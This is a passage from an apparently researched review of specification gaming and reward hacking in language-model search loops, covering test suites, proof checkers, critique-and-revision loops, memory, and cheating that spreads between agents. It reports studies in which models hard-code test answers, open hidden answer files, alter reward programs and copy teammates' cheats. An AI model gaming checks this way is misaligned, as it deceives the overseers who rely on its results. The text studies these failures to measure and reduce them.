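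These audits measure how often wrong patches pass. An experiment on 449 software issues, also reviewed by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what further attempts add. Models wrote their own tests and then revised their patches in response to the results. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After revision, 251 passed the models' own tests, and 64 of those failed the withheld ones. Revision thus raised the number of accepted patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. In the worked example, late acceptances are unreliable because they come from harder tasks. The same may be true here, but revision may also have fitted the patches more closely to the tests.

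Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open what would happen with model-written ones, which may reflect the generator's misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models falsely told that an input list was sorted wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests that would have exposed programs relying on the false premise.

Generated tests can still help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding them cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27 to 2.11 percent. A reduction of that size would raise the ceiling on the hard tasks in the worked example from 33 to 66 percent. But new tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-ABS reports that its added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the developers' patch and had to be revised or removed.

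Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes differ from one time to the next. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure cut that rate by a quarter.

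### Are false positives gaming or just errors?

One might object that none of this is gaming, because the model made a mistake and the tests missed it. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list, and the model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

GenProg shows why a lack of intent doesn't rule out specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues recount that when the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another project, the tests compared outputs with target files, and one candidate deleted those files, which gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. Most people would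 call these programs cheating if a person had submitted them. They came from blind changes to code and were kept because they passed the tests, as was the function that mishandles decimals.

The decimal bug also meets the earlier criterion for an exploit, because adding a single test with a decimal would make the program fail. As with the wrong date, the search turns a mistake into gaming. In the worked example, one attempt leaves wrong answers on 1.5 percent of tasks, and these are plain mistakes that the tests missed. With unlimited attempts, the share rises to 34.2 percent, mostly because of the search.

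A high rate of false positives is not evidence that a model tends to cheat. Stroebl and colleagues describe weak models' solutions as exploiting the limits of the tests, which goes too far if it implies that the models aim to do so. Also, not every failure on a stricter test is a real mistake. One HumanEval task doesn't make clear what to do with an empty list, and some programs failed the extended tests because they raised an error instead of returning an empty list.

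### Proof checkers

If f were zero, the ceiling would disappear, and proof checkers come close to this. In a system such as Lean, the generator writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. A wrong proof doesn't pass, so p/(p + f) equals 1 for any p above zero, and a search can continue for as long as the budget allows. Brown and colleagues sampled proofs for 130 maths problems in this way. The checking still needs some care because Lean has a placeholder, *sorry*, that lets a writer leave a step unproved. Ma and colleagues' system rejects any proof that uses it.

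The formal statement may still not mean what people wanted. One issue in Ma and colleagues' benchmark concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. Their formal specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification. The checker would correctly accept a proof that it did, so the false positive would come from the statement rather than the proof.

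A theorem's statement is often short enough for a person to check once, however many proofs the search tries. Specifications for real software are harder to get right. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification and verify its program against it, it resolved 84 to 86 percent of issues, as judged by the hidden tests, about the same as without verification. Given a correct specification, it resolved 94 to 96 percent. Auditors approved only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote, and rejected the others mostly because they left some of the required behaviour unconstrained.

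The proof also doesn't apply directly to the patch that people run. The checker verifies a version of the code written in the checker's own language, and Ma and colleagues rely on language-model auditors to confirm that this version matches the Python patch. Even for issues that Claude resolved, about half of the specifications it wrote failed the audit, so a finished proof is weak evidence for a patch until someone has checked the statement it proves.

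## Critique-and-revision loops

A test suite or proof checker gives a generator little more than a pass or fail result, but a judge's written comments also identify what is missing. If the judge overrates some feature, a few rounds of revision in response to its comments can therefore produce that feature far more often than sampling without feedback would.

Suppose a judge model gives extra marks to essays that end by stating their moral, and an author model writes such an ending in one draft out of 200. The best of five drafts will have that ending at most 2.5 percent of the time. Now suppose the judge's comments call for deeper reflection, and the author model adds a moral in 60 percent of revisions to essays that lack one. After two rounds of comments, 84 percent of essays have the ending (1 − 0.4²). Best-of-n sampling would need about 366 drafts to match that rate. A mark from 1 to 10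 carries at most 3.3 bits of information and doesn't show which feature earned it, so the comments provide most of the guidance.

A GPT-3.5 transcript printed by Pan and colleagues shows something similar. A student's essay describes failing to get a school choral-speaking team to come to practice. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for details, with a comment that it lacked vivid sensory descriptions. The author model changed little beyond the wording. For example, the wind that "was howling so loudly" now "howled loudly". The judge raised the mark to 8, with comments praising the vivid sensory descriptions and requesting more on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The author model then added two sentences at the end asserting that it had, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the author model returned the same text again, the marks for depth and details dropped by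 one and two points respectively. This is only one transcript, but it shows how an author model can satisfy a comment without making the improvement the comment was meant to produce.

Two groups described in-context reward hacking in 2024: Jane Pan's, and that of Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt. The second group's paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, distinguishes two ways feedback can produce it. In *output refinement*, the model uses feedback to rewrite a particular text, as the essay author does. In *policy refinement*, feedback changes how the model goes about its task. For example, an agent whose purchase fails because of a spending limit might split the next purchase into smaller ones. Policy refinement doesn't require a critic, since an error message is enough feedback.

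Feedback can also change the standing instructions that a system applies to every later input. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a case from a production system in which a rewritten prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of the model's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same. (Notes that an agent keeps between attempts can have a similar effect, and the next section covers them.)

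### The essay study

Pan and colleagues used 23 application essays from 2019, too early for a language model to have helped much with them. During the five revisions, the author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange, which gives four combinations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 92 chains of revisions.

To measure true quality, the researchers hired 23 freelancers through Upwork. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities, and all had done a trial round on essays of known quality. Three of them marked each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. Nobody marked two versions from the same chain, so they couldn't reward an essay for having improved. A second copy of the judge, the *offline judge*, also marked each essay. Unlike the *online judge* in the loop, it saw none of the exchange, and its marks never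 reached the author.

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar marks. The online judge's marks then climbed and levelled off, while the readers' marks fell in the last round. The readers agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their marks for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one revision or dropped in the last few. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the readers'. GPT-4's online marks were also higher than the readers', but the readers' marks were rising towards them by the end.

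The offline judge's scores are the most informative result in the study. The offline judge was the same model as the online judge, so it had the same biases when scoring an essay. If the revisions had merely added features that GPT-3.5 overrates, the offline judge would have overrated them too. The excess must therefore have come mainly from the exchange in the online judge's context, which included its own earlier comments and the revisions that responded to them.

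The four combinations complicate this explanation. The gap between the online judge and the readers was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one model saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the mixed settings included more history than the setting where both models saw one round. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the context matters more than its length. They suggest that as the same exchange fills both contexts, the instructions that separate the two roles make up a smaller part of what each model reads, and both start to misread the rubric in the same way.

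That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Each combination had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in the other doesn't establish that the settings differ. The study also had no control in which the author revised without a judge. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept revising its own answer with no judge to stop it, and its ninth answer beat its sixth only 40 percent of the time. Too much editing could therefore explain some of the fall in the readers' marks, though it wouldn't explain why the online judge's scores didn't reflect the decline.

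### Self-bias

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score. Six models translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and some also did writing and mathematics tasks. Each model criticised its own output and revised it for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

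A translation starts at a perfect score of 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. One Yoruba sentence means that four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now found no errors and scored it 0.

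Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored a sample of 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. The table shows how much each model overrated its own translations relative to the student's scores.

| Model | Points too high before revision | Points too high after ten rounds |
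|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores did not measurably improve for any of the three. A constant overestimate wouldn't change the ranking, so GPT-4's 6.5-point rise is more worrying than GPT-3.5's high starting figure.

The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic metric, but no more accurate. Revision also helped GPT-3.5 in a task that required a text to include about thirty given words. It used all of them in about 2 percent of its first drafts and 20 percent of its fifth revisions, but its own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

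### Three reasons for inflated marks

Xu and colleagues' judge saw only the latest version, so the history of the exchange can't explain their results, and the two studies probably found different effects. The author and judge may share blind spots that lead both to mistake the same feature for quality, the history may bias the judge's scores, or the loop may keep revisions that scored too high by chance (the winner's curse again). Having other judges score the final text can help separate these causes.

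| Cause of the inflated marks | Same judge, without the history | Different model, without the history |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | Marks stay too high | Marks fall, unless it has the same blind spots |
| Influence of the history | Marks fall | Marks fall |
| Chance errors that the loop selected | Marks fall | Marks fall |

Having the original judge mark the text again with the same history removes chance errors but keeps the influence of the history. The winner's curse requires selection by score, so it cannot explain the essay loop, where every revision went on to the next round whatever its mark. The offline judge also makes blind spots an unlikely explanation. That leaves the history, though it is unclear why it mattered less in the mixed settings.

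Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing a text's history affects LLM judges. Eight judges marked 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier mark. The earlier marks were random numbers below 4, the pass mark. The note lowered the average mark for seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In a separate test on real message classifications, GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of another model's errors when it judged afresh, but only 11 percent when it saw the wrong label. In the essay transcript, by contrast, the earlier marks went as high as 8 and 9 out of 10. High marks may pull later ones up, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low ones.

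Xu and colleagues' loop selected by score, so some of the growth in self-bias is probably the winner's curse. The loop may have kept the mistranslation about mice only because GPT-4 happened to overlook the errors that time. Selection also increased self-bias without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B picked the best of its own independent translations, it overrated its pick by 14.1 points with four candidates and 20.9 with thirty-two, compared with 8.75 for a single translation. Blind spots would also raise these figures, so they don't show how much of the increase was due to chance. Chance is enough to explain the inflated scores in Hu and Tang's loops, because the evaluator there was an answer key with no stylistic preferences or memory.

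Xu and colleagues' best evidence for shared blind spots comes from a test without a loop. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations in their own style. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models judged them to be better. In a similar experiment in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), one Gemini model rewrote documents and another judged their relevance to a search query, but the second model did not judge the rewritten documents more relevant. Perhaps style matters less for relevance than for translation quality. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots.

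A critic with better information can avoid the problem. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own comments with those of a program that could see the human translation, quality rose steadily. In the mice example, GPT-4 then needed only two revisions to get the translation almost right. But this critic had the right answer, so the result shows that accurate feedback helps but doesn't show that any outside critic would help.

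### Current models and separate judges

The essay study and Xu and colleagues' loops used models that are now old, and each model judged its own work. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested every pairing of seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A writer model found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a paper. A grader model marked 26 items and commented on each, and the writer revised twice. The grader saw the files and a report of whether the code ran, but not its own earlier marks.

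The average mark rose from 59 to 76 percent. The six models other than the writer gave the final versions an average of 73 percent, so most of the improvement seems to hold outside the loop. They gave 65 percent to versions the writer had revised twice without feedback. Half of this eight-point advantage depended on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose first drafts often presented invented data as real. Without it, the averages were 78 and 74 percent. The six graders aren't fully independent, since in most pairings they include the grader used in the loop.

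On average, models marked their own final work about 9 points higher than the other models did, but the gap varied widely. Haiku 4.5 overrated itself by 37 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 23, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol underrated themselves by 7 and 3. Using the same model to write and mark the work therefore doesn't always inflate the marks. Models that were generous to themselves also tended to be generous to everyone, so much of the gap may be due to leniency rather than favouritism.

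When a grader marked the same final project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in marks in the third round were within this noise. Feedback also led some writers to break working code. Gemini 3.8 Flash's projects ran in 17 of 21 cases at first, but in only 12 after two revisions. Agreement between graders is also weak evidence of quality. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project, only one of them, simulated data, substantially changed the marks.

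*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) compared specific comments with a plain request to improve the draft. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote patent applications, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. At the fastest setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.33 after four rounds of plain requests and to 6.71 with the judge's comments, so about 70 percent of the gain didn't depend on the comments. At a slower setting with more reasoning, the share was about half.

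Whether the rest of the gain was real depends on what improved. A patent attorney marked 22 of the drafts, and the attorney's overall marks correlated with the judge's at 0.72, though the judge's averaged 1.85 points higher. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The attorney would probably agree with the judge that revised figures were better, but a higher score from the judge for revised claims is almost no evidence that the attorney would prefer them.

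Researchers can run the same kind of loop on a paper before they submit it. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) had Qwen3.6-35B review and edit 984 papers for ten rounds, which in some scenarios raised the overall score of 36 percent of them. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one DeepSeek model to review papers and another to revise them, and human evaluators also saw improvement. Yet when the reviewer compared a model-written paper with a human paper on the same topic, it preferred the model's 66 percent of the time and the human's 26 percent, even though the model-written papers reported predicted results from experiments that hadn't been run. Human reviewers didn't share this preference. A model can evidently give useful advice on revising a paper and still be unreliable at comparing papers.

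Feedback can also be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that no correct program could pass them. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote programs and revised them, seeing one failed test at a time. The share of correct programs fell over the rounds for every model. In one example, a program that passed all 16 hidden tests failed most of them after the model rewrote it to satisfy a wrong test. Resampling would have rejected the correct program too, but the model wouldn't have seen which wrong output the test expected.

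Most of the models erred most often by reinterpreting the problem so that the faulty test made sense, and few hard-coded the wrong answer as a special case. GPT-5 often undid such a reinterpretation when the next test contradicted it, while Claude's errors tended to accumulate. The models had no warning that a test might be wrong, so this looks more like misplaced trust than cheating. It is still specification gaming in the sense used here, because the revised programs satisfied the stated test but missed its purpose.

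### Side effects on a goal that nobody scored

The two groups that described in-context reward hacking use the term slightly differently. In the *Feedback Loops* experiment on output refinement, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Jane Pan's group notes that reward hacking normally concerns a single goal and an imperfect measure of it, whereas avoiding toxicity is a second goal. Pan's group gave its judge and its human readers the same rubric so that any divergence between them would concern the goal itself.

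There are good arguments for the narrower definition. If engagement really rose, the evaluation was correct, and a more accurate measure of engagement would not change the result. Almost any heavily optimised text also gets worse in some respect, so anyone allowed to add goals afterwards could find reward hacking in almost all of it.

But people who ask for engaging tweets don't usually want abusive ones, just as Sims didn't want creatures that travelled by falling over. An unwanted side effect lowers true quality whether or not anyone scored it. As with the surprises of evolutionary search, the test is what the operator wanted before seeing the result. The loop gamed the specification if the operator would have rejected toxic tweets, but not if the operator knowingly accepts toxicity in exchange for attention, even though the tweets may still do harm.

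The narrower definition also has a practical weakness. When the judge and the readers use the same rubric, comparing their scores can't reveal a side effect that the rubric doesn't cover. The essay study may contain one. GPT-3.5 added sentences to the choral-speaking essay saying that the experience had since influenced the student's leadership style. The student had written only that they had held ever since to one principle, that a leader should inspire rather than force. In a college application, it matters whether such statements are true, but the rubric covered only conventions, depth, details and style.

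## Exploits kept in memory and copied between attempts

When an author model and a judge share a context, they lose what they learned from the exchange once the operator clears the context. Many agents avoid this loss by storing notes, past solutions or teammates' code for later attempts to read. *Retention* means carrying material from earlier attempts into later ones. It lets a search keep an exploit it found once, whereas best-of-n sampling must find the exploit again for every task.

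Suppose an exploit works on each of 100 similar tasks, always gets the top score, and turns up in one fresh attempt in 1,000. Best-of-10 finds it on a given task about 1 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰), so it returns the exploit on about one of the 100 tasks. Now suppose a loop also makes ten attempts per task, but keeps its best candidate and adapts it to the next task. By the end of task k, it has made 10k attempts and has found the exploit with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰ᵏ. This probability rises from 1 percent on the first task to 63 percent on the hundredth. On average, the loop returns the exploit on 37 of the 100 tasks.

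That average combines two groups, since more than a third of such loops never find the exploit and the rest use it on every task after they discover it. Someone who checked only the first ten tasks would have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Retention also lets a loop build an exploit in parts, as in the earlier example of the twenty yes-or-no choices. (AlphaEvolve, covered in the next section, keeps a whole population of programs for later ones to build on.)

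A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate can also discard a genuine solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search instead chose a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those and none of the held-out ones. Across 30 programming tasks, though, keeping the best version so far did not reliably do more harm than always continuing from the latest version. It produced the largest gap between visible and held-out results with the coding agent Codex, but with another agent, OpenCode, both methods did better than a branching search.

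The example of the 100 tasks assumes that every later attempt copies the stored exploit. A language model that reads the exploit may ignore or report it, so the rate of copying has to be measured in experiments.

### Reflection on failed attempts

In an early experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) let four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) read their own failed attempts at tasks from an earlier study of dishonest behaviour. Depending on the task, a model could score highly by agreeing with a user's philosophical views, overpraising a user's poems, misreporting a checklist (in two versions) or altering the program that computed the reward.

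After each attempt, the model was given its reward. If the reward was too low, the model was prompted to reflect on how to do better, and it tried again with all its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The run stopped at the first success. McKee-Reid and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning, though no weights change.

On the harder version of the checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never gamed the reward in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of runs with reflection. The rates for the other three models rose from just above zero to as much as 97 percent, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds. Extra tries alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. With no cases in 10,000 attempts, its true rate is probably at most about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a run would need about 67 independent attempts to have a 2 percent chance of gaming the reward,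 and these runs allowed only about ten. Even with reflection, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever altered the reward program without further training.

McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that gaming was the only way to earn a high reward. An honest model kept seeing a low score and a request to improve. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model finds an exploit when honest work always scores low, not how often it would choose one when honest work also scores well. Some attempts also looked like misplaced helpfulness, because the models tried to complete unfinished checklist items although the prompt said it was too late.

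Because each run stopped at the first success, only failures carried over. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) let models continue after a success. The models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with full memory of earlier games and access to a file system with the answer in a hidden file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the file, but almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models never opened it.

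Finding the file takes exploration, but opening it again takes one command. This is a plainer explanation for the repeated use than calling it "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do. Memory seems to be the cause, because without it the games would be close to independent, and using the file in one game would do little to predict its use in the next.

### Memories of what earned a good rating

A memory can lead to gaming even if it contains only past actions and their ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. None of the seven models tested did anything unsafe without the history, but in more than 60 percent of cases with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the kind of action that had earned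 high ratings at the expense of the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for.

The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary work would produce such a misleading memory. In a separate simulation, an agent built up a memory over 100 customer conversations. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, then deteriorated abruptly after one unjustified refund earned a high rating. We would expect this pattern when a loop retains a rare discovery, but this was one simulation with only ten test requests at each check.

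Deleting a faulty memory entry may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that agents often store rules and summaries as well as records of what happened. A faulty rule shapes the next attempts, and the agent then derives the same rule from those attempts. Their alternative stores only attempts and outcomes and derives new guidance for each task. It had the highest success rate on held-out tasks among the designs they compared. They studied errors in general, and an exploit may be harder to remove with this design because its recorded outcomes are good.

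### Copying between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on copying, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent was one model session that submitted work, and four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. All the models' weights stayed fixed.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade changing or bypassing the tests and writing code for particular test inputs. They also told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted code as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

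Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted". Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence. Team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the sentence was left out.

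In later rounds, 94 percent of agents cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. Agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so an all-honest record is partly a sign that agents rarely cheat on that problem.

The experiments in which Vaid chose the contents of the record avoid this bias, and the effect remains large. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

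Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents worked on two problems in one conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for the first problem cheated on the second 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record was empty. The record for the second problem was empty in both cases. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on the full conversation.

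Vaid studied spread on a larger scale with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others, though this comparison again mixes problems with very different cheating rates.

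Some agents cheated without copying the planted agent. Only six agents in each network, about 3 percent of the 191 that were not planted, could see its code, so most of the first 11 percent to cheat had seen no cheat. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail led some agents to cheat. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The planted cheat did not spread on the second network problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

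Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for when an exploit spreads. Suppose each new agent reads k programs that passed the tests, and a small share x of these contain the exploit. The agent reads one with the exploit about kx of the time and then copies it successfully with probability θ. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the exploit's share of the new passing programs is about kθx/u. Its share therefore grows if

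R = kθ/u

is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With five programs to read and a 10 percent chance of copying, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks where 80 percent of honest attempts pass, and 2.5 on hard tasks where 20 percent do. The exploit dies out on the easy tasks and spreads on the hard ones, although the agents are equally willing to copy it, because hard tasks supply fewer honest programs to dilute it.

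The experiments started with small open models that had learned exploits in training. Other models, whose weights were fixed, read programs that the small models had written for different tasks, then wrote their own. After reading ten programs from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit 85 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so less than 1 percent of the time. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could revise, it used an exploit in about a quarter of cases. In some chains on hard tasks, the exploit became more common after the original model was no longer in the chain, as each program added more persuasive comments to justify it.

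GPT-5.5 had a low copying rate and Claude Opus 4.7 had a high one, which is roughly the reverse of Vaid's ranking of the two companies' models. The two studies covered different model versions and exploits, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

### Imitation, permission or optimization

An agent that cheats after seeing a cheat may be copying the example, may have inferred that the rule against cheating doesn't apply, or may have been trying to pass the tests all along and now knows a method that works. Vaid favours the second explanation, permission, and tested it by showing agents the same cheat and changing only the record's description of it.

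Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. If agents only imitated what they saw, this line should have made no difference. But the drop doesn't show whether agents were responding to permission or optimizing for results, because a penalty indicates both that the cheat is forbidden and that it leads to a worse outcome. The label "accepted" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that the team tolerates the method or that the method succeeds.

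The same problem affects the sentence about acceptance, which led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat without any example to copy. Vaid reads it as permission, but the agent also learns from it what counts as success. The 14 percent of agents that cheated after seeing only honest failures are easier to explain by optimization. They had no cheat to imitate and no sign that anyone would tolerate one, but they could see that honest code didn't pass.

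Yet the example has a large effect even without labels. When the record contained a cheat but neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 with an empty record. Most agents also repeated a cheat that was labelled rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. These agents may have been imitating the example, but they could also run the visible tests and see that a rejected cheat still passed. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than copying the example word for word.

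Stored errors are better evidence of imitation, because an agent gains nothing by copying them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents tend to follow remembered examples and that mistakes in memory spread to later tasks. When the researchers added noise to the stored examples of AgentDriver, a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

Evidence for permission comes from a setting where there was no technique to learn. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose an office supplier under an environmental regulation that ruled out the cheapest ones. Telling the models that another company had been fined raised compliance sharply in some of them, in one condition from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Telling them that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, significantly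 lowering compliance in only two models. The models could already choose a cheap supplier, so the news could change only their estimate of what was allowed or of the likely penalty. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed both.

Vaid also searched Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for an internal signal that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for an explicit statement of permission, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, and most of the shift from 0 occurred without the label.

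When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 percent did if it was labelled accepted. The example was the same in both cases, so imitation alone can't explain the difference. Most likely, agents learn the method from the example and use it because they take the label as permission or as proof that the cheat succeeded.

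### Tasks that invite cheating

Vaid took the problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered tests so that they contradict the task description. Any program that passes must break the specification, which makes cheating easy to count. Because no honest program can pass, u is zero in the formula from Hu and colleagues, and any tendency to copy is enough for an exploit to take over the passing programs. On ordinary tasks, honest successes limit its spread. In Hu and colleagues' chains, genuine solutions generally diluted the exploit on the full set of tasks, but not on hard tasks alone.

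Zhong and colleagues found that instructions also affect how often models cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of one set of problems under a loose prompt and on 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On a harder set based on real software projects, the option to flag a task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate across models from 33 to 38 percent.

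Vaid's instructions forbade the cheat and offered an alternative, so permissive wording doesn't explain the high rates there. The sentence about acceptance encouraged the cheat, but it is realistic, since many software teams accept code automatically once it passes the tests. Faulty tests are realistic too, since the tests for some of the competition problems described earlier rejected correct solutions.

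The number of exploits available to copy may be unusual. In SpecBench, where a genuine program can pass every test, Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap between visible and held-out results came from programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination. However, in most of the games and models that Roth and colleagues tested, harder versions led to more use of the planted exploits.

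The 94 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. It better measures how likely an agent is to copy a cheat that a teammate has already got accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and how often one arises in deployed teams is still unknown. Even a low rate would matter, as the example of the 100 tasks shows, because a cheat found once in 1,000 attempts can end up in more than a third of the results if every later attempt inherits it.

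## Language models searching over programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs an evolutionary search over computer programs, using a language model instead of random mutation to alter them. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and returns a score. In each round, the language model receives some of the higher-scoring programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these within a fixed time limit, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best to build on in later rounds. The model's weights stay fixed, and AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator.

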